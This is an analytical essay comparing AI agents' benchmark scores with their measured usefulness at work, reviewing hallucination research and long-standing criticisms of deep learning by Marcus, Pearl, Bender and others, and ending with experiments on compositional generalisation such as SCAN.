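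Most jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and mistakes that have consequences. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they do not require working with anyone else, and a single error has serious consequences in only a few of them. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

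## Benchmark results compared with results at work

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

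The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about how much the tools helped them still matters, because much of the later evidence about AI at work also comes from asking people how much it helps them.

### Why METR could not repeat its trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, and METR again decided at random when they could use AI.

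| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

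Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved. But lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged some developers from taking part, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Some also wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, so the times being compared did not always cover the same amount of work.

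METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The trial is only very weak evidence of how much, and Bowley rightly objects to posts that present the 18% as METR's finding. As one alternative, METR is considering having each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would probably make even more of them refuse to take part.

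### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the jobs employees give them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that better data of this kind are needed because benchmarks may not reflect how far AI is automating real AI research. OpenAI has published such data since September 2026.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may have removed many tasks whose results are hard to check. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

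The November update estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. According to OpenAI, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results differed widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its update reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

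| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. If a team gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving tasks, the agents will succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rises to 70% of the tasks, success will rise to 63% without any improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the overall rise.

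The September data give some reason to take the warning seriously. Agents' work on monitoring and technical help had grown especially fast since January, and agents later did best at these two kinds of work. But OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. It is unclear which effect was larger. The doubling of the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months probably reflects some real improvement, but the size of the increase doesn't measure how much agents improved.

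Staff opinion is more favourable than the success rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers suggest that the tools are useful, but they are poor evidence of how much time the tools save, because METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

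### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares company data with METR's time horizons. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

Naam estimates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with about every five extra index points, so an index score gives a rough horizon for a model METR has not tested. The horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies estimated horizons of about nine hours and six hours. Naam concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that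 the gap is widening.

Part of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR timed newcomers, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's time estimates assume such an expert, dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of about three and four. Naam accepts that experts are faster but argues that a factor of ten is not enough to explain the gap. OpenAI's September report does not specify how well the person in its estimate knows the company's systems, so the right correction could be smaller. The correction also matters less to employers, because they have to compare an agent with their own staff.

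The 80% figure is also unreliable, because both of the October success rates that OpenAI emphasises are below 50%. Estimating an 80% horizon from them requires extending a curve to much shorter tasks. The rough estimates below come from drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two results for each month, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

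| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes; at 37%, the curve would be flatter and the horizon only 10 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon by only a few minutes. An error of two percentage points can therefore change Naam's ratio by half or more, even without any change in the tasks that researchers delegate.

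The choice of success rate also affects whether the gap seems to be widening. On these rough curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October, which fits Naam's claim that progress inside OpenAI has been much slower than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest results.

The size of the gap also depends on what people delegate. METR's tasks are all possible and come with the information needed to do them. At work, a researcher can hand an agent a vague idea to see what happens, since a failed attempt may take little of the researcher's time. A low success rate could partly reflect how freely people use the agents. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for some of this, but nobody outside the companies can check it against the original sessions.

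Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent will reliably do several hours of a company's work. His factor of 30 is much less certain, because most of it could come from the difference between experts and newcomers, and the rest is small enough to depend heavily on the choice of curve and tasks. Naam estimates that the gap with the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid automation, is a factor of over 100, which is harder to explain in these ways.

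Agents can also contribute substantially even if their horizon for unaided work is short. After an investigation at Anthropic, METR judged that AI-assisted research had probably accounted for most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave a more cautious assessment, finding that AI was automating some parts of AI research at Google but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

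### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid work outside AI companies. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from the freelance market, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation and data analysis. They total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. An agent does each project from start to finish, and reviewers compare its result with a paid professional's.

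The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work would satisfy a paying client. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, has three reviewers judge each result, takes the majority verdict, and reports that the reviewers agree 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the first agents failed almost every project. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

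The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 set the record. The Decoder gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.17% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers had assessed only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models' rates. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so agents may now be able to exceed 16.1%.

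The rise from about six successful projects to 35 is clear progress, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents it as such. But the success rate is lower than METR's software results might suggest. On a typical METR curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have about a 40% chance of completing a 25-hour task. The comparison is rough, because a few very large projects may raise the average length and most of the projects aren't programming. Still, it suggests that a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how well an agent will do other work, such as architectural drawing.

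The automation rate can also hide useful work. An agent that completes most of a project but makes one unacceptable mistake gets the same failing score as an agent that produces nothing. A freelancer might save hours by starting from the first agent's files and correcting the mistake.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from professional occupations. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. Employees often have to work out what a task is before starting it.

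### Why success on tests carries over only partly

Much of the information an employee uses never appears in the instructions. Lee observes that tasks at work are often connected and that their goals may change as people work on them. A new employee can ask a colleague why the team rejected an earlier design, while an agent may have only the code and a short request.

Better access to a company's records can solve part of this problem. OpenAI's research teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. As agents took over more of the troubleshooting, attendance fell and one team stopped holding sessions. Agents seem to do well when they can search for the missing context, but it is harder to give them knowledge that nobody has written down.

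Standards are also often unwritten. For example, METR found earlier that project maintainers would reject many patches that pass automatic tests. A maintainer also cares whether the next programmer will understand the code. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers similarly complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed close checking before anyone used it at scale.

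Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to check. METR acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes, that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Real research requires such care because a badly planned training run can waste a lot of expensive computing time. This may be one reason OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

When a result is hard to check, a person has to spend time reviewing it. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the agent's result takes r hours. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, the average human time per task is

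r + (1 − p)T

Delegating a task to an agent saves time on average only if checking the result takes less time than the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the limit is 83 minutes. A 30-minute check would reduce the average time to about 2.1 hours, but a 90-minute check would raise it to about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. An agent with the same success rate on two kinds of work can therefore speed up one and slow down the other, depending on how long the results take to check. In practice, a failed attempt may contain useful parts, which makes delegation more attractive than this formula suggests.

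The time needed to check agents' work can also limit how much a whole team gains. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent eight hours checking that work would have about 10.5 minutes for each hour of it.

Even if checking were free, speeding up one part of a job would have a limited effect on the rest. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

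1/((1 − f) + f/k)

A researcher who spends half the week writing code and starts doing it five times as fast will finish the week's work 1.67 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the main bottleneck.

An elevenfold increase in agent work since May has not yet brought a comparable increase in measured progress. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference may not be meaningful. Research done with this year's agents may also take time to affect new models.

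## The main criticisms of deep learning and the predictions they made

Well before anyone used agents at work, critics of deep learning predicted that good test results would not carry over to messier conditions. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) contains the best-known list of their objections. Marcus considered deep learning a good way to classify things when data are plentiful and the test resembles the training data, and he did not want to abandon it. But he thought it would need help from other methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system as flexible as a person across many kinds of task.

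Marcus traces many of his concerns to a weakness he found in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy numbers. The networks received each number in binary, with one input per digit, and trained only on even numbers. They could copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they turned 15 into 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, and a weight whose input is always 0 has a gradient of 0, so training never adjusted the weights attached to that digit. A person would probably have guessed the general rule, "copy the number". Marcus argues that later networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because they generalize between training examples but not beyond them.

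| Concern | What it predicts | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Needs too much data | A network can't use a new concept after one definition | Partly right. Models can use a word defined in a prompt, but training takes far more text than a person ever reads |
| 2. Learns superficially, transfers poorly | Small changes to a task cause failure | Partly right. The best score on a test of unseen games is 81.2%, but progress on unusual machine-learning problems has not clearly sped up |
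| 3. Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Nested structures cause failure | Overtaken. GPT-6 Astra settled two open conjectures in Lean, a language built on nested expressions |
| 4. Struggles with open-ended inference | Models fail when a text does not state the answer | Partly right. Models do well on hard exams, but METR found none of their designs for AI evaluations useful |
| 5. Is not transparent | Nobody can read the reason for an output from the weights | Still standing. To detect cheating, METR has to search through what models did |
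| 6. Makes little use of prior knowledge | Models fail common-sense questions without special training | Overtaken. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge |
| 7. Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Models misjudge the effects of actions | Not testable as stated. Agents can find the cause of a software fault, but that does not settle what is "inherent" |
| 8. Assumes a stable world | Performance drops when conditions change | Partly right. Search tools supply recent facts, but agents did worse on METR's messier tasks |
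| 9. Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Confident errors continue as scores rise | Still standing, although the best models make fewer errors |
| 10. Is hard to engineer with | Developers cannot guarantee behaviour in new conditions | Still standing for the network itself. Developers add some guarantees in ordinary code |

The sixth concern has held up worst. Marcus gave examples such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Chatbots now answer them routinely, although no one programmed the relevant facts into them. Marcus had considered training without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a film, but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Pretraining on text is a similar method, and it produced most of the advance.

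### Reliability and false statements

False statements that a language model presents as fact are known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that they begin as ordinary statistical errors in pretraining and persist because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing earns

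p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a three-point penalty, more than 75%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of such tests instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

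Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* deducts one point for each wrong answer, so its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. About one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who can't check the answers may be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

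Reliability on this test has improved quickly. When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis recorded a new best score of 33 in spring 2026 and 44 in September. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement. However, the test deliberately asks difficult questions, so its error rates do not measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

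A low hallucination rate can also be misleading on its own. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined to answer most of the questions it would have got wrong. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but it is not in the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

People often judge an answer by how confident it sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is reliable. They asked five freely available models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered these, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with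 39.1% for the complete questions.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one, so hedging was a weak warning. None of the five models was a frontier model, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. We can therefore infer little about the best models from these error rates, but they show that a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is right.

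It is unclear how far developers can reduce these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, but the proof does not establish how common errors must be on the questions people actually ask. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right, which suggests that better training and scoring could make more use of this ability.

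Agents can be unreliable in other ways too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over 24 months had brought only small gains in reliability. Their 12 measures include whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with reworded instructions and knows when it is likely to fail. For a task that the agent completes with probability p, they measure the consistency of its results as

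(2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 out of 100 tasks and fails the other 20. A second agent has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.36. The first is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

This measure can also fall when an agent improves. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time drops from a consistency of 1 to 0. The effect on the overall result is limited, since this measure makes up only a ninth of the reliability score. The study also came out before the models of autumn 2026, so it can't show whether the recent gains in factual reliability extend to agents.

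### Other critics of the technique

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues compared machine learning with how children learn. They argued that people learn quickly because they start with ideas about objects and other minds, build models of causes and recombine what they know. One of their examples was a network that trained for about 924 hours on each Atari game, while a human player practiced for two hours. Researchers can test this criticism by measuring how much experience a system needs. Pretrained models now learn some new tasks from a few examples, but only after a huge amount of training.

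Judea Pearl's objection concerns causation. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl distinguishes between observing that two things go together, predicting what happens if someone intervenes, and working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and they match in 90% of cases. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with 90% probability. If Y causes X, setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at 50%. Both cases produce the same observations, so no amount of observation can determine which is true without further assumptions.

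The argument is sound for any method that learns only from observation, but language models do not quite fit that description. Their training text includes the results of experiments and people's explanations of causes. An agent can also intervene, for example by changing a line of code and running the program again. It is harder to test whether the agent then understands causation or has only learned useful procedures.

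Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend themselves with sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

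As a prediction about performance, Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment has held up badly, since chatbots can give sensible advice about unusual emergencies. But the octopus had seen only two people's conversations, while language models train on a huge range of text and, in many cases, images. Bender and Koller could also accept that all of a system's answers are correct and still deny that it understands them.

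Yann LeCun regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan. These would still be neural networks, so LeCun is criticising language models and not deep learning in general. In talks, he has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that n words stay on course is

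(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, this gives 37% for 1,000 words and almost zero for 10,000. But reasoning models can notice and correct their mistakes, so the errors are not independent and many are not final. Agents that complete tasks that take people many hours are strong evidence against this version of the argument, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's wider claim that learning from text leaves out most of what an animal knows about the physical world.

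### Sutton's reply

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave an influential answer to such criticisms in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat those designed around human understanding of the game. Speech and image recognition followed a similar pattern. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge helps at first but later tends to hold progress back.

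This explains well why Marcus's sixth concern failed. Developers gave language models common sense by training them on more text, without first working out how to represent that knowledge. But the lesson is a generalisation from past cases, and it cannot show that computing power will keep growing or that more of it will fix every weakness. Successful networks have also had some knowledge built in, and Marcus gives the design of convolutional networks as an example.

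### Claims that no score can settle

Some of these disagreements are about what systems can do, such as whether agents give consistent results, learn a new game quickly or predict the effect of an action. Tests can answer these questions. If a model keeps passing new tests of this kind, the critic's prediction is wrong, even if the critic still dislikes how the model works.

Other criticisms depend on what words such as "understanding" mean. Bender and Koller's claim follows largely from their definition of meaning, so a higher score can't refute it. Nor can a higher score settle whether a network represents causes "inherently". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make both kinds of claim in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that general intelligence requires flexible performance in new situations, which is testable. They also argue that increasingly good statistical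 approximation is different from intelligence. If a system performed flexibly everywhere, no further test could decide whether it was "only" approximating.

The conceptual claims still matter for questions such as whether a chatbot can sincerely promise something. But they do not by themselves predict what a model will fail to do, and critics have sometimes treated them as if they did.

### How dated predictions turned out

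| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Too optimistic |
| Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Failed |
| Forecasters: a best score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark | 2021 | June 2022 | Too low; the score was 50.3% |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | None | Wrong about capability, largely right about reliability |
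| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Miles Brundage: AI will be able to do eight of ten set tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |

Hinton said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that not one radiologist had lost a job to AI by then. He noted that the systems read images but mostly ignored the text of a patient's history. A network could therefore beat a doctor at finding one disease in a scan and still be unable to do a radiologist's job.

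Musk missed his target for robotaxis completely, but some sceptics understated the industry's progress. In his 2024 review of the essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout. Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023, though the service was limited to a few areas.

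Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports results for MATH, a set of competition problems, and for MMLU. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

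Some optimistic predictions also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, but none did. These are selected examples, but they fit the difference between AI's results on tests and its results at work. People tended to underestimate progress on defined tests and overestimate how soon AI would replace drivers and doctors.

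Marcus's essay is hard to score because its predictions had no deadline. He suggested that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen faster than before. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, which is a narrower claim and still unsettled. In 2024 he reviewed the essay himself and judged it "right on the money". But many of the statements he marked "still true" were hard to get wrong, because they described AI in 2022 or expressed undated doubts.

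His financial warnings were easier to prove wrong. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites recent falls in technology shares and repeats a warning he first gave in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Six months of falling share prices are not enough to show that the original warning was right.

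The bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is much more precise. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters put Brundage's chance at 17%.

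Three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Even if AI does everything else on the list, Brundage will lose unless it also does at least one of these. Marcus could therefore win even if AI can follow films, write briefs and program reliably, so a win would not show that his concerns about ordinary reasoning were right.

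### The dispute over hybrid systems

Marcus's preferred remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. Ordinary software does this too, and an instruction to add 2 to x works for every number, including those nobody has tried. In Nautilus, Marcus argued that hybrids could use knowledge already written down in symbolic form, calculate more reliably and be easier to inspect and verify. He also cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played.

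Many famous successes combine neural networks with symbolic methods. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading Go players, used networks to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search program to explore sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry used a language model to suggest extra lines and points, and a symbolic program to work out what followed from them. Models that write proofs in Lean rely on its checker to reject proofs that look convincing but are wrong.

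Marcus now claims more broadly that AI companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023 but do not want to admit it, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). One of the column's examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose harness became public by accident in March 2026. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of its code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

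That percentage is weak evidence of which part solves the difficult problems. Software needs many lines of code to manage files and permissions, but those lines do not determine how to fix a bug. The charge of concealment is also weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on harness design. If every program around a model counts as symbolic AI, any useful product would confirm Marcus's view, because even a chatbot needs software to display its answers.

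Better evidence comes from changing either the model or the software around it and keeping the other fixed. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to give answers in an exact format, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It reached 100% only when OpenAI added a program that blocked any other format. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unseen games, with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one that used memory features designed by Google. But better models had also raised the best score by any model with the minimal harness from 0.5% in March to 81.2%.

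The critics were therefore right that exact rules outside the network would remain useful. Hinton, according to Nautilus, called further investment in symbolic methods "a huge mistake", and he was wrong. Sutton's argument holds up better than Hinton's because Sutton named search as well as learning among the methods that benefit from more computing power. Symbolic programs such as proof checkers also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so even when a model runs without tools, some of its ability may come from having been trained with them.

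Marcus calls today's additions "patches" and says the field has to start again from scratch. Many researchers share at least his doubt about scaling. In a March 2025 survey of 475 specialists, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But recent changes to harnesses give little support to starting again. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. He said that what remains, apart from the visual interface, is mostly security, permissions and automatic checks. Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but if his account is right, better networks are taking over the work that needs judgment, and ordinary code is still used where results must be guaranteed.

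## Experiments on whether neural networks generalise and reason

Many of the critics' claims are about how a network handles problems that were not in its training data, which experiments can test. Researchers have mostly studied this with artificial tasks, because they can then control exactly which examples are new.

A hypothetical network learns arithmetic from written examples. Its training data contains additions and multiplications of numbers below 100. It also contains some two-step calculations, but never an addition followed by a multiplication.

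| Test question | What the training data contained | What a right answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 30 | This exact question | Memorisation is enough |
| 13 + 30 | 12 + 30 and 14 + 30, but not this question | Interpolation is enough |
| 4,812 + 7,730 | No numbers this large | Coping with distribution shift |
| 12 + 30, then × 4 | Both steps, but never in this order | Compositional generalisation |

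Memorisation means reproducing a stored answer, and interpolation means estimating an answer from similar training examples. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on, so it describes the test questions rather than an ability of the network. New combinations of known parts are one kind of distribution shift.

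A right answer doesn't show how the network found it. The network could answer 43 to the second question by adding, or by picking the number between the neighbouring answers, 42 and 44. Researchers therefore look at which kinds of question networks get wrong.

### SCAN and new combinations of words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test of compositional generalisation in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Their dataset, SCAN, has about 21,000 simple commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "walk twice" means WALK WALK. They divided the commands in several ways, each time training recurrent networks on some and testing them on the rest.

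| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which appeared only on its own in training | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "jump" and "walk twice" but could not carry out "jump twice". A person who learns a new verb can use it in such phrases immediately. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to real patterns in the training data. "Jump" never appeared there with another word, so a network could fit its examples perfectly by treating "jump" as a word that always stands alone.

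*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation, and proposes the reverse task of turning actions back into commands. Models that did well in one direction did not always do well in the other. Lake and Baroni's follow-up with Loula, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in other phrases, and found a considerable degree of generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN but made unsystematic errors, as if they had not fully learned any of the rules.

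In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni themselves showed that an ordinary transformer could learn to combine words. They trained a small one on a long series of miniature languages, changing the words' meanings each time. Memorising meanings didn't help, so the network had to learn to combine whatever meanings it was given. It then got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right and did about as well as people on a similar test with made-up words. This is good evidence that composition doesn't require symbolic rules built into the network. But the network got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training, so it had learned only the kind of generalisation it had practised.

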